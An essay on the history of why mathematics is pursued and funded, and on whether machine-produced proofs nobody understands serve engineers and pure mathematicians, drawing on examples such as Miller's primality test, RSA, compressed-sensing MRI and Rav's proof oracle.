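In 1754 Denis Diderot, editor of the *Encyclopédie* and a competent amateur mathematician, predicted that within a hundred years Europe would not have three great geometers left. He thought the science would stop where Euler, d'Alembert and their contemporaries had taken it. He expected their works to last like the pyramids, whose builders people still admired although nobody at the time could read the hieroglyphs.

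In *Pensées sur l'interprétation de la nature*, Diderot gives a theory of why people take up a science and later leave it. A new science attracts people who want prestige, want to understand what everyone is talking about, or hope to make a name. Others take it up as a trade or because they like it. Their combined effort quickly takes the science as far as it can go. As discoveries get harder, only the very best can win esteem, so the crowd leaves. Those who remain are "mercenaries" who earn their living by it and a few people of genius, whose feats the public goes on admiring even after noticing that they are useless. Diderot adds that usefulness limits everything and would soon limit geometry.

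He also complained that mathematics was a kind of game. Both are series of problems to be solved under given rules, he argued, and the mathematician's objects no more exist in nature than the player's do. He thought mathematical truths were exact in their own world but lost their exactness when applied to the physical one, and he recommended experiment instead.

Twenty-seven years later, Lagrange agreed with the forecast. On 21 September 1781 he wrote to d'Alembert that the mine of geometry was perhaps already too deep, and "unless one finds new veins it might have to be abandoned". He added, in the translation given by *Joseph-Louis Lagrange (1736-1813)*, that physics and chemistry were now richer and easier to exploit, and that geometry's place in the academies might one day be like that of the chairs of Arabic in the universities. Such worries were common. *Mathematics and the Exact Sciences*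 (1985) traces the same warning back to Bernard de Fontenelle in 1699, and notes that d'Alembert and the Marquis de Condorcet urged their colleagues not to lose faith. As late as 1810, the astronomer Jean-Baptiste Delambre thought the power of analysis "almost exhausted", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Jean-Baptiste-Joseph Delambre*.

Denis Diderot predicted in 1754 that within a hundred years Europe would have fewer than three great geometers. In June 1854, one great geometer, Bernhard Riemann, lectured on the foundations of geometry to an audience that included another, Carl Friedrich Gauss. George Boole published *The Laws of Thought* the same year.

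Both men were wrong partly because they treated the stock of problems as fixed. Lagrange did leave room for new veins, and one of them ran through his own work. In 1770 he had asked why formulas exist for solving equations of degree three and four. An equation of degree four has four roots, a, b, c and d, which can be ordered in 24 ways. But the expression ab + cd takes only three different values when the letters are shuffled, and these are the roots of an equation of degree three, which is easier to solve than the original. For degree five, the same approach led Lagrange to an equation of degree six, which is harder, and he got no further. Niels Henrik Abel showed in 1824 that no general formula for degree five can exist. Évariste Galois then attached to each equation the group of shuffles that its roots allow, and showed that the structure of this group determines whether a formula exists.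 *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) takes this as a model of how a problem that resists solution can produce a new kind of object, which then raises its own problems.

Fraser likewise dates the inventions that mark modern mathematics, including non-Euclidean geometry, logic and set theory, to the nineteenth century. None of them was a continuation of Lagrange's work.

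Another vein opened in front of Lagrange, and he thought it was a mistake. In December 1807 Joseph Fourier told the Paris academy that he could build practically any curve by adding up simple waves. One of his examples was

½x = sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − ¼ sin 4x + …

for x between −π and π. At x = π/2 this becomes π/4 = 1 − ⅓ + ⅕ − …, which mathematicians already knew to be true. At x = π every term on the right is zero and the left side is π/2, so the formula fails there. Kahane (2011), in *Fourier, Legendre and Jacobi*, went looking for Lagrange's objection and found a single page on which Lagrange derives a contradiction from the formula. With it was a second page in Fourier's handwriting, explaining that Lagrange had used the formula outside the range where it holds.

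Fourier wanted trigonometric series to calculate the temperature inside solid bodies. Later mathematicians wanted to know exactly which functions these series could represent. By the 1870s, the mathematicians working on such questions were no longer trying to calculate temperatures. Georg Cantor came to the theory of infinite sets in that decade by asking how many points he could ignore and still be sure that a function has only one such series.

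### Fourier against Jacobi

Fourier thought that mathematics had two purposes, public benefit and the explanation of nature. He reproached two young men, Abel and Carl Gustav Jacob Jacobi, for working on elliptic functions, which generalise the sine and cosine, instead of heat. Siméon Denis Poisson repeated the reproach in 1830 in a report on Jacobi's book. On 2 July Jacobi wrote to Adrien-Marie Legendre that a philosopher like Fourier should have known that "the unique purpose of science is the honour of the ...", and that by this standard a question about numbers mattered as much as one about the system of the world.

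The phrase later became a motto for pure mathematics. The full letter, which Kahane prints, is less of a manifesto. Jacobi is pleased with the report but annoyed by one sentence in it, and he regrets that Fourier died before finishing his book on equations, since such men, he says, are rare. Neither man's career fits his slogan very well. Fourier's unfinished book was on a pure subject that had occupied him since his teens. Jacobi later lectured on dynamics, and physicists still use the Hamilton–Jacobi equation.

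"The honour of the human mind" is also not quite the same as curiosity, because a person can satisfy curiosity in private, while honour requires an achievement that others can recognise. It is closer to the scribes' pride, but extended to humanity as a whole.

Fourier also called the deep study of nature the most fertile source of mathematical discoveries, and his own series are good evidence for that. This claim is about where mathematics comes from, so one can accept it and still agree with Jacobi about what mathematics is for.

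### Mathematics becomes a profession

In 1830, a mathematician with Jacobi's views needed someone to pay him. Abel had died of tuberculosis the year before, at twenty-six, without a permanent post. A letter announcing a job for him in Berlin was written two days after his death. Gauss, the greatest number theorist alive, earned his salary as director of an observatory. In Paris, Legendre had been fighting since 1824 for the pension he lost after refusing to vote for the government's candidate for a place in the academy. Baker and Stigler (2005) have published his letters about it to four successive ministers of the interior.

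German universities came to sustain mathematics by combining teaching with research, which did not depend on ships or on ministers' favour. Their mathematics teaching had earlier been poor. The *Memorial speech for Carl Gustav Jacob Jacobi* reports that the lectures in Berlin were too easy for Jacobi, who taught himself from Euler and Gauss, and that Gauss lectured to a handful of listeners. At Königsberg, Jacobi began to teach his own unfinished research. With the astronomer Friedrich Bessel and the physicist Franz Neumann, he formed the nucleus of a revival of mathematics at German universities, according to *Jacobi, Carl Gustav Jacob*.

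The Prussian state had a practical reason to pay for research in pure mathematics. From 1810 it required teachers in its academic secondary schools to pass an examination, so it needed people to train them. The ministry wanted teachers who knew their subject well, and it accepted the professors' view that they would learn it through contact with research. Pure mathematics could therefore support itself by being taught. The state had no particular use for theorems about elliptic functions, but it needed people who understood mathematics and could teach it.

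The leading journal of the period shows how quickly the balance shifted toward pure mathematics. August Crelle, a civil engineer who helped plan one of Prussia's first railways, founded it in 1826 as the *Journal for Pure and Applied Mathematics*. It filled with pure mathematics by Abel, Jacobi and others, and people joked that a small change to the German title would make it read "pure unapplied mathematics".

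In *How Applied Mathematics Became Pure* (2008), the philosopher Penelope Maddy gives an intellectual reason for the shift. Galileo, Newton and Euler thought they were finding the mathematical design of the world, so they drew no firm line between mathematics and its application. In Maddy's account, several developments undermined this view. Mathematicians began to study structures with no known physical interpretation. Non-Euclidean geometry showed that more than one geometry was consistent, so geometers could no longer claim to be simply describing space. It also became clear that even successful equations describe idealisations. Euler's equations, for instance, treat water as continuous, but by about 1910 physicists had convincing evidence that it is made of molecules.

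On this view, mathematicians supply abstract models and scientists choose whichever fits. Diderot had made much the same point, complaining that mathematical truths lose their exactness when applied to the physical world. He thought this was a reason to give up mathematics, but a century later mathematicians thought it left them free to study whatever they liked.

In Maddy's account, curiosity about mathematics was largely curiosity about nature for mathematicians such as Newton and Euler. People may always have enjoyed mathematics, but the idea that it needs no connection to the world is about two hundred years old. Her account counts against the view that curiosity in the modern sense has always driven mathematics.

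### Hardy and von Neumann

G. H. Hardy wrote the best-known defence of that idea, *A Mathematician's Apology*, in 1940, when he was in his sixties and felt his creative life was over. He gives three motives for research: intellectual curiosity, professional pride, and ambition, which includes the desire for reputation, position and money. He would not believe a mathematician who claimed to be driven by a wish to benefit humanity. He was proud that his own work had never been useful. He judged mathematics by its beauty and, as Gangloff recalls, called the mathematician a "maker of patterns".

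Hardy, who is often quoted in support of curiosity, listed it as one of three motives, along with professional pride and ambition. The other two depend on other people's standards. Professional pride is dissatisfaction with work that falls short, and ambition needs an audience able to judge. Hardy's account of his own motives is also more reliable than his claim that his work was useless. In 1908 he wrote a short letter to the journal *Science* to settle a question in genetics. If a fraction p of the copies of a gene are of one type and q = 1 − p are of the other, random mating produces the three possible pairs in the proportions p², 2pq and q². The first type's share in the next generation is p² + pq = p(p + q) = p, so it does not change. Every geneticist learns this as the Hardy–Weinberg law. Hardy thought the point trivial, which fits his view that the useful parts of mathematics are mostly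 dull.

In 1938 a British government board asked mathematicians for help with the equations of oscillating circuits used in radio. Mary Cartwright took up the problem and brought in J. E. Littlewood, G. H. Hardy's long-time collaborator. They found that a simple-looking equation could have very irregular solutions.

John von Neumann, who had done important work in both pure mathematics and physics and had worked on the atomic bomb during the war, published *The Mathematician* in 1947. Like Fourier, he argued that much of the best mathematics began with problems from the natural sciences. Once a subject exists, he thought, it develops independently, and mathematicians choose its problems largely by aesthetic standards. He saw nothing wrong with this for a time, but he warned that a subject far from its empirical source may split into many insignificant branches and become a mass of detail,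 because people pursue whatever is easiest. His remedy was a "rejuvenating return to the source", meaning fresh ideas from experience.

He allowed that a subject might stay healthy if related subjects kept in contact with the sciences, or if the people working on it had exceptionally good taste. He also acknowledged that differential geometry and group theory had developed with no application in view and later proved useful in physics. His warning is that pure mathematics needs something to guide it, either contact with the world or the judgement of people who understand it. People cannot exercise that judgement on results that nobody follows.

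The later history of entropy supports von Neumann's remark about sources, because an idea from the study of steam engines and gases helped answer a question in pure mathematics. In the 1950s, mathematicians studied idealised dice that are thrown forever, and wanted to know when two of them are the same process. "The same" means that some code translates almost every sequence of throws of one die into a sequence of the other and back, loses no information, and preserves the order of time. Nobody had a way to tell most pairs apart. Gangloff describes how Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai, in Moscow, borrowed entropy from the physics of gases. For a die whose faces have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is the sum of the terms pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ), and two dice with different entropies cannot be the same process. A fair coin has entropy 1 and a fair four-sided die has entropy 2, so they are different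 processes. A five-sided die with probabilities ½, ⅛, ⅛, ⅛ and ⅛ has entropy ½ × 1 + 4 × ⅛ × 3 = 2. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that two dice with equal entropy are always the same process, so this die and the fair four-sided one are the same process although they have different numbers of faces.

### War and Cold War money

The Second World War persuaded governments that scientists of almost any kind were worth supporting. The engineer Vannevar Bush argued in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to the US president, that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends" but that practical progress depends on it. The US navy set up the Office of Naval Research in 1946, and its mathematics programme, under the mathematician Mina Rees, funded a good deal of pure mathematics. The National Science Foundation followed in 1950.

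This was a practical argument for leaving people free to follow their curiosity. The navy hoped that some results would prove useful, though it did not expect a military use for any particular theorem in topology. It also wanted a supply of able mathematicians whom it could call on in an emergency, as it had during the war.

In 1960 Stephen Smale, a young American with a National Science Foundation fellowship, spent several months in Rio de Janeiro, where he did some of his thinking on the beach. He had conjectured that, roughly speaking, chaotic behaviour was a rare exception in systems that change over time. Norman Levinson wrote to tell him that a simplified form of Cartwright and Littlewood's radio equation was a counterexample. Smale turned the example into geometry and got the "horseshoe", a rule that stretches a square, folds it over and lays it back across itself, which became one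 of the basic models of chaos. A question from radio engineering had become pure mathematics in about twenty years, with public funding. In 1968 the president's science adviser, Donald Hornig, complained in *Science* about mathematicians who thought that the public should pay for mathematical creation on the beaches of Rio.

In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a military function, and civilian agencies had to take over some of the work. A number of mathematicians had to find other funding, though they were no less curious than before. Fermat had done mathematics in his spare time out of curiosity, but curiosity alone could not have supported the thousands of full-time researchers who had government funding during the Cold War.

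### Whether anyone had a theorem that nobody understood

Patrons and mathematicians could want different things for so long because one person could usually satisfy both. Until the computer proofs of the 1970s, anyone who wanted a new theorem needed a person who had worked through the reasons for it. Gamburd says that for three centuries, with a few contested exceptions, there was no gap between what mathematicians certified and what some human understood. This slightly overstates the case, because a person can follow every step of a proof without seeing why the theorem is true, and the understanding of a very long proof may be spread over several people. But someone had at least worked through each part.

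The nearest thing to an exception was Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with little formal training. In January 1913 he sent Hardy a letter containing around a hundred formulas and hardly any proofs. Hardy recognised some, could prove others with effort, and found a few unlike anything he had seen. He concluded that these had to be true, since nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. For years afterwards, as Gangloff recounts, Hardy and Littlewood proved claims that Ramanujan had reached by an intuition neither of them could reconstruct.

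They rightly didn't accept all of Ramanujan's claims without proof. One of them, about how accurately a certain formula counts the primes, was false. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians relied on proof because it was the only method of checking intuitions that worked on a large scale, and that it was never what they valued most. Ramanujan's story fits this, but it also fits the view that Hardy wanted to know why the formulas were true. Hardy could only check the formulas or learn why they were true by proving them, so nothing he did can show which he wanted more.

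None of this history shows whether people would have thought mathematical results worth having without the understanding, because they never had the chance to take the results alone. The Prussian ministry got trained teachers along with its theorems, and the US navy got experts it could telephone. When Euler factored Fermat's number, he got both the answer and a rule that explained where to look for factors.

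## What people who apply mathematics need from a proof

People who apply mathematics often use results and leave it to others to understand the proofs. Engineers look up formulas in handbooks, and most people who fit a line to data on a spreadsheet could not prove that the method works. Until now, though, someone else could prove these results. If these users need only the result, a proof that nobody can follow would serve them as well as any other.

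### A primality test that relies on the Riemann hypothesis

In 1976 Gary Miller published a way to test whether a large number is prime. Browsers and banks need such methods because RSA, a common kind of encryption, starts from two secret primes, often 1,024 bits (about 308 digits) each. Trying every possible divisor of a number that size would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Miller's test can show that an odd number n is composite (not prime). We write n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, with d odd, and choose a positive number a smaller than n, called the base. We divide aᵈ by n and take the remainder, then square it s − 1 times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. This gives a list of s remainders. If n is prime, squaring the last one would leave remainder 1, because aⁿ⁻¹ does by a theorem of Fermat's, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1. So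 the list must either start with 1 or contain n − 1. If it does neither, n is composite.

For n = 91, n − 1 = 2 × 45, so the list has one entry, the remainder of a⁴⁵. If the base a is 3, the remainder is 27, because 3⁶ = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1 and so 3⁴⁵ has the same remainder as 3³. This is neither 1 nor 90, so 91 is composite (it is 7 × 13). Base 10 would not have shown this, so mathematicians call 10 a "liar" for 91. Since 10³ = 11 × 91 − 1, the remainder of 10⁴⁵ is 90, as it could be if 91 were prime.

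To be sure that n is prime, we need to know how many bases to try before a composite n must fail. The bases that a composite n passes with all belong to a subgroup, a set of remainders in which the product of any two is also in the set. This subgroup always leaves out some remainder that shares no factor with n. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions is true, the subgroup must leave out some number below 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. Roughly, the hypothesis means that primes are spread evenly among the possible remainders, and a subgroup containing every small number would contain too many of the small primes. So if the hypothesis is true and n passes with every base up to 2(ln n)², n is prime.

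For 91, that means trying bases up to 40. For a 1,024-bit number, ln n is about 710, so the limit is 2 × 710², or about one million.

A program that runs this test uses the hypothesis only to decide when to stop. The programmer has to trust that 2(ln n)² is far enough, but the calculation doesn't use the reason why. Until November 2026, an answer of "prime" meant "prime, if the hypothesis holds". Alpöge's proof removed that condition because it covers the generalized hypothesis. Nobody had to change the program or read the proof, and a two-page proof would have had the same effect.

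### How little this changed

Two weeks after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, the cryptographer Sophie Schmieg wrote in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) that it means "nothing at all" for cryptography. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* had predicted that a proof would have sweeping consequences, including for the mathematics behind cryptography.

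Miller's test shows why. Hardly anyone uses it, because in 1980 Michael Rabin found a version that chooses the bases at random and doesn't need the hypothesis. For any composite number, at most a quarter of the possible bases fail to reveal that it is composite. The chance that a composite passes forty random tests is therefore at most 1 in 4⁴⁰, which is less than 1 in 10²⁴ and smaller than the chance of an error from a hardware fault. Testing forty bases takes a small fraction of a second, while testing a million would take minutes.

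People who want certainty had other options too. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published the AKS test, which is always right, provably efficient and independent of any unproved hypothesis. In practice it is so slow that people who need a guarantee use other methods, which also don't depend on the Riemann hypothesis. So the 2026 proof removed the condition from a test that people had already stopped using.

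Key generation does rely on one theorem about the distribution of primes, but it was proved in 1896. Key Material explains that programmers can use this result, the prime number theorem, to estimate how long a search for a prime will take. Near n, about one number in ln n is prime, so a program that picks random odd numbers of 1,024 bits will need about 355 attempts on average.

RSA is secure only if factoring large numbers is hard, and no one has proved this, its most important assumption. As Bryan (2026) points out in *Is public-key encryption in danger of collapse?*, we know only that factoring is currently hard. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, AI agents working with cryptographers made it slightly easier by finding two ways to cut the cost of attacks on 1,024-bit keys, an old standard. Keys of 2,048 bits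 or more remain secure. Users protect themselves against such advances by choosing longer keys, without waiting for a proof that factoring is hard.

### Experience in place of proof

In *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, Trefethen, an applied mathematician at Harvard, argues that several famous problems lost most of their practical importance while they were still open. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Computers had already found more than twelve trillion zeros on that line. Trefethen estimates that a zero off the line beyond that range would change the count of primes too little for current computers to detect. He also quotes the number theorist Peter Sarnak, who knew of no "knockout consequences" of the original hypothesis and found it interesting mainly in its generalized form.

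The twelve trillion zeros do not help with Miller's test, however. For a 1,024-bit number, the test relies on functions tied to numbers of up to about 300 digits, and nobody has computed the zeros of most of these functions. A user who wanted certainty from the test therefore needed a theorem.

Many users settle for less. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, finds the best way to divide limited resources, such as aircraft among routes. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the plan as it goes. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built problems in which it visits every corner, about 10¹⁵ of them when there are fifty variables. On the problems companies actually have, it usually finishes after a modest number of steps. Trefethen calls it a workhorse of large-scale optimization. The method had been in use for half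 a century when Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng gave a good explanation of its speed in practice in 2001.

Trefethen says that engineers were never troubled by the lack of a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations always have smooth solutions. He wrote before OpenAI announced that a fluid under a smooth force can develop a singularity. If singularities turned out to be possible, he thought, the next scientific task would be to understand why they matter so little in real flows. That task requires more than knowing that singularities can occur, because a researcher would have to study how they form and how a small disturbance affects them.

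### When the result alone is not enough

Rabin's test shows what a user can gain from the ideas behind a theorem. Miller's argument already contains the reason random bases work. The liars belong to a subgroup smaller than the whole group, and by Lagrange's theorem the size of a subgroup divides the size of the group, so the subgroup contains at most half of the members. A random base therefore exposes a composite number at least half the time, whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true. (A more careful count improves this to three-quarters.) Someone who knew only that bases up to 2(ln n)² are enough if the hypothesis holds would have had no reason to expect any of this.

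In other cases, the theorem does not quite fit the user's problem. In 2004 Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Tao proved that a signal consisting of a few spikes can be recovered exactly from a small random sample of its frequencies. The method is to choose the signal with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that agree with the sample. This raised hopes of faster MRI scans, which are slow because the scanner has to measure so many of an image's frequencies.

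But the theorem's assumptions don't hold for a scanner, which has to measure along smooth paths and cannot jump between random frequencies. Real images also contain noise and are rarely a few spikes on a blank background. In 2007 Michael Lustig, David Donoho and John Pauly got the method to work anyway. They kept the idea behind the theorem, that leaving out measurements in an irregular pattern makes the errors look like random noise, so software can separate them from an image with a simple structure. They designed irregular patterns that a scanner could follow, with more measurements at the low frequencies, where most of an image's strength lies. An oracle that confirmed the original theorem would not have told them whether this would work.

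Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, argues that a result nobody understands is in practice "a sealed box", because people cannot apply a theorem unless they understand its assumptions and conclusion and can tell which cases it covers. This is true, but all of it concerns the theorem's statement, which can be readable when the proof is not. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes about twenty lines of Lean, however long a proof may be. An unreadable proof hides why each hypothesis is there and how much of the conclusion would survive without it. Users can do without this knowledge if their problem fits the theorem exactly, but Lustig and his colleagues needed it because their problem only nearly fitted.

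### The argument from unplanned usefulness

The usual practical case for pure mathematics is that some of it proves useful in ways nobody could have planned. Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made this case for science in general in his 1939 essay "The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge". He argued that the real credit for radio belonged to James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who had no practical aim, and that Guglielmo Marconi merely added the last step. But Flexner was careful about the future, writing in a passage quoted by Srivastava, "We make ourselves no promises".

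Park (2026) claims in *The Wandering Must Continue* that pure mathematics is useful because people pursue it without a particular use in mind. Park thinks that if governments paid only for work with an identifiable benefit, they would get shallower mathematics and fewer benefits.

The favourite example of pure mathematics that found a use is number theory, which Hardy was proud to think useless. RSA encryption depends on a theorem that Euler published in 1763. With the tiny primes 3 and 11, the owner of the key publishes their product, 33, and the exponent 3. To send the message 4, you work out 4³ = 64 and send the remainder on division by 33, which is 31. The owner raises 31 to a secret power, 7, and the remainder is 4 again. This works because 20 of the numbers below 33 share no factor with it, and Euler's theorem says that the 20th power of any of them leaves remainder 1. Raising the message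 to the power 3 and then 7 gives its 21st power, which therefore leaves the same remainder as the message itself. Anyone who knows the factors can find the secret power, since 20 = (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). With primes of 300 digits, nobody knows a practical way to find the secret power without knowing the factors.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented the RSA encryption system in 1977. They needed Euler's theorem to be true and had to notice that it applied to their problem, but they could have taken the theorem from a list of results without proofs.

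Physicists have borrowed concepts more often than theorems. In 1854 Riemann described how to measure distance in curved spaces of any number of dimensions. Nearly sixty years later, Albert Einstein needed such a geometry for his theory of gravity. Eugene Wigner gave another example in his 1960 essay on the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg found rules for calculating with atoms, and Max Born recognised them as the rules for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which mathematicians had worked out long before. Physicists then applied matrices to the helium atom, where Heisenberg's original rules made no sense, and got the right answer to about one part in ten million.

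Wigner's example gives much weaker support than the RSA example to the idea that people who apply mathematics could rely on proofs no one can read. Born recognised matrices in Heisenberg's rules only because he had studied matrices. If they had been defined only in a machine's proof that no one had read, he could not have recognised them.

### How often pure work turns out to be useful

These stories are all about successes, and people rarely mention the theorems that have had no use for two hundred years. A fair test would be to take a random sample of pure results from, say, 1850 and count how many have been used outside mathematics. The famous cases also do not show that the pure work had to come before the application. Euler's theorem is now a routine exercise for undergraduates, so the inventors of RSA could probably have proved it themselves if they had needed to.

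Citation studies come closer to a fair test, because they include papers that led to no application. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University traced the links between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research papers. They built a network from the citations in both, according to Kellogg Insight, a magazine of the university's business school. A paper that a patent cites is at distance 1. A paper that no patent cites but a distance-1 paper does is at distance 2, and so on. Of the papers with at least one citation, 80 percent had a path to a patent, and 61 percent of the patents had a path back to a paper. The typical distance was two to four steps. Mathematics was among the fields farthest from patents.

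Jones said the connections were much more widespread than he had expected. Esposito (2026), in *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, used a similar method on research funded by the US National Science Foundation in all fields. He found paths to patents from 360,419 papers, with a median length of three steps and an average of eight years between the paper and the patent application. Another 194,452 papers had no path by 2021.

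A path like this is weak evidence that the invention needed the paper. Suppose every paper gets ten citations. Then, ignoring overlaps, a thousand papers are three citations away from the original, and a patent has to cite only one of them for the original to count as linked. Authors also cite papers for background or out of politeness. The 80 percent figure also leaves out papers that nobody cited.

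Patents also miss a lot of useful mathematics, because nobody can patent a theorem, and weather forecasters and statisticians use a great deal of mathematics without patenting anything. So the true share of useful papers could be higher or lower than these figures suggest. The studies are strong evidence that pure research is connected to technology. But we can't tell from them how much technology we would lack if mathematicians had done less pure research, or whether the people citing a paper had followed its proof.

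### Whether applications have to wait for digestion

Tao gives a reason to think that applying mathematics takes more than knowing which statements are true. He describes five stages in solving a problem: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone writes it up clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and finally they work it into the standard theory of the subject. In the last stage, the result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and a place in the textbooks. Tao thinks this stage is the slowest and most valuable, and he says that many applications become feasible only when it is complete.

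Relativity is a good example of this. Riemann's lecture contained almost no formulas. Over the following decades, mathematicians turned his ideas into a method of calculation, which Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita set out in a long paper in 1900. When Einstein asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help in 1912, Grossmann found this method for him. RSA is another example, since Euler's theorem, which RSA relies on, had been in textbooks for generations.

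Tao claims only that "many" applications depend on full digestion, and that seems right, but some important ones have needed much less. Fourier calculated temperatures with his series long before anyone could say exactly when they work. The MRI researchers needed three years to reach an application. Miller built his test on a hypothesis that was still unproved fifty years later.

Digestion may also have been necessary only because people had to learn a theory before they could apply it. A theory that only three specialists could follow was of little use to an engineer. An AI system that can work with an undigested theory might remove this obstacle. Tao partly answers this in his essay by pointing out that AI systems learned their mathematics from theories that people had digested and rewritten over centuries. Future systems may not need people to keep doing this, since they could also learn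 from mathematics that other AI systems have organized.

### If machines supply the theorems and apply them

Flexner's argument is a reason to develop mathematics before anyone needs it. Nobody could have produced Riemann's geometry in the week that Einstein needed it, so it was lucky that somebody had started sixty years earlier. This reason gets weaker as theorems take less time to produce. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours over Navier–Stokes. If a company can get the theorem it needs within a week, it has less reason to support people who might prove it by accident decades in advance.

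Ordering theorems on demand would also help users whose problem nearly fits an existing theorem. Lustig and his colleagues had to guess which parts of the result would still hold in a scanner. A future team could describe the scanner to an AI system and ask for a theorem about it. Practical use would still lead to new mathematics, perhaps more than ever, but the money would pay for computing instead of research by people.

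The main reply is that somebody has to judge whether a theorem's assumptions hold in a given case. Park writes that after a bridge collapses, the question is never whether the certificate was valid but what was missing from the model. "Never" is too strong, since miscalculation has caused some collapses, but a valid theorem can certainly mislead people who apply it where its assumptions don't hold.

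In 2018 Martin Albrecht, Jake Massimo, Kenneth Paterson and Juraj Somorovsky examined the primality tests in widely used cryptographic software. One package, OpenSSL, tried only a few random bases on large numbers. That is enough when the number is random, because most large composites have very few liars (bases for which a composite passes the test), but not when an attacker supplies the number. The team built 2,048-bit composites for which almost a quarter of all bases are liars, and OpenSSL's default test declared them prime one time in sixteen. The advertised error rate of one in 2⁸⁰ relied on correct theorems about random numbers, which did not apply to these composites.

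To spot the danger, a person had to know what the theorem assumes and where the numbers come from, but didn't have to follow a proof. To build the composites, the team also had to know which numbers come close to the worst case, and that knowledge comes from the proof. An AI system might manage this part, since DeepMind's agents have done comparable work on RSA alongside cryptographers. But a system can't work out from the theorem alone whether strangers will be able to supply the numbers. Someone who knows how the software will be used has to tell it or give it a way to find out.

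So the reply makes a good case for having engineers who can read a theorem's statement carefully, and a weaker one for having people who do research in pure mathematics. Park believes careful reading and pure research go together, because the necessary judgement is a by-product of years of undirected research. That may be true of some people, but Park does not compare them with engineers and applied mathematicians who learned the same caution from practical failures.

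## Whether a proof nobody understands achieves what mathematics is for

Engineers can often use a theorem while ignoring its proof. Pure mathematicians usually have no practical use for a theorem, so it is unclear what they gain from one whose proof they cannot follow. Mathematicians and philosophers debated this long before any machine could prove a difficult theorem, mostly through thought experiments about machines that could.

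### Machines that only give answers

In *Science and Method* (1908), Henri Poincaré pictured a machine that takes in axioms and delivers theorems, like the legendary Chicago machine that turned live pigs into hams and sausages. Its owner would not need to know what the theorems meant. Gamburd, who quotes the passage, adds that Poincaré saw one good use for such a machine. Because it has no intuition, it can derive all of geometry only if the list of axioms is complete, so it would expose any unnoticed assumption. But Poincaré thought it would be deadly for teaching. To understand a theory, he wrote, you need the reasons that led people to it as well as the assurance that nothing blocks the route.

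Twenty years later, David Hilbert and his colleagues hoped for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any statement is provable. Hardy said in a 1928 lecture that it was fortunate no such procedure existed, since with one "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". Church and Turing confirmed in 1936 that none exists. But Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that a program can still search through every possible proof in a given system and will eventually find a proof of a statement if there is one. The search is usually hopelessly slow, but AI can speed it up by suggesting which steps to try. A machine could therefore settle every statement mathematicians care about, even if it failed on most others.

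In his 1999 essay "Why Do We Prove Theorems?", the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined PYTHIAGORA, a computer that can tell its owner at once whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought this would be a disaster. New concepts and methods, he argued, are "inextricably bound to the search for and the discovery of proofs", so people who got answers without searching for proofs would stop inventing new concepts and methods.

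One of Rav's examples was Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Around 1920 Viggo Brun tried to prove it with a sieve, a method of crossing out numbers. To write 40 as a sum of two primes, we cross out every n below 40 for which n or 40 − n is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Only 11, 17, 23 and 29 survive, which gives 11 + 29 and 17 + 23. For large even numbers, it is hard to show that anything survives, because small errors in counting the crossed-out numbers add up. Brun limited the errors by crossing out fewer numbers, and showed that every large enough even number is the sum of two numbers with at most nine prime factors each. This didn't prove the conjecture, but number theorists have used sieves ever since. An oracle that told Goldbach in 1742 that his conjecture was true would have answered his question without giving him these methods.

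Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, tells a similar story about himself. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He took the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61, …) and then the differences between those (12, 18, 24, …), which go up by 6 each time. Experimenting with other powers, he discovered for himself that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant row of n!, though he got nowhere with Fermat.

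Gowers did not know that Euler had settled the case of cubes more than two centuries earlier. His search was fruitful even though the answer was already known, which suggests a gap in Rav's argument. Rav assumes that people would stop searching once they had the oracle's answer. Some would, but others would still want to know why it was true. Galois, for example, developed his theory of equations after Abel had settled the case of degree five. Klainerman notes that Abel's original proof is now essentially forgotten, while Galois's ideas changed the whole of algebra.

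Rav's oracle would also reveal more than he acknowledged, because we could use its yes-or-no answers to construct a formal proof of any true statement that has a reasonably short one. We would first ask whether the statement has a proof of at most a million symbols, then at most half a million, and so on, until we knew the length of the shortest. Then we would ask whether a proof of that length begins with a symbol from the first half of the alphabet. If the formal language has 64 symbols, six such questions would identify the first symbol, six more would identify the second, and we could continue to the end. We could check the resulting proof and still have no idea why the theorem is true.

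### Understanding as the product

The argument that such a proof fails to do its job runs roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians prove theorems in order to understand mathematics.
2. A proof can be formally correct without helping anyone to understand anything.
3. An argument can help people to understand mathematics even if it is not correct.
4. So formal correctness is not what makes a proof valuable, and a correct proof that nobody understands lacks the thing that does.

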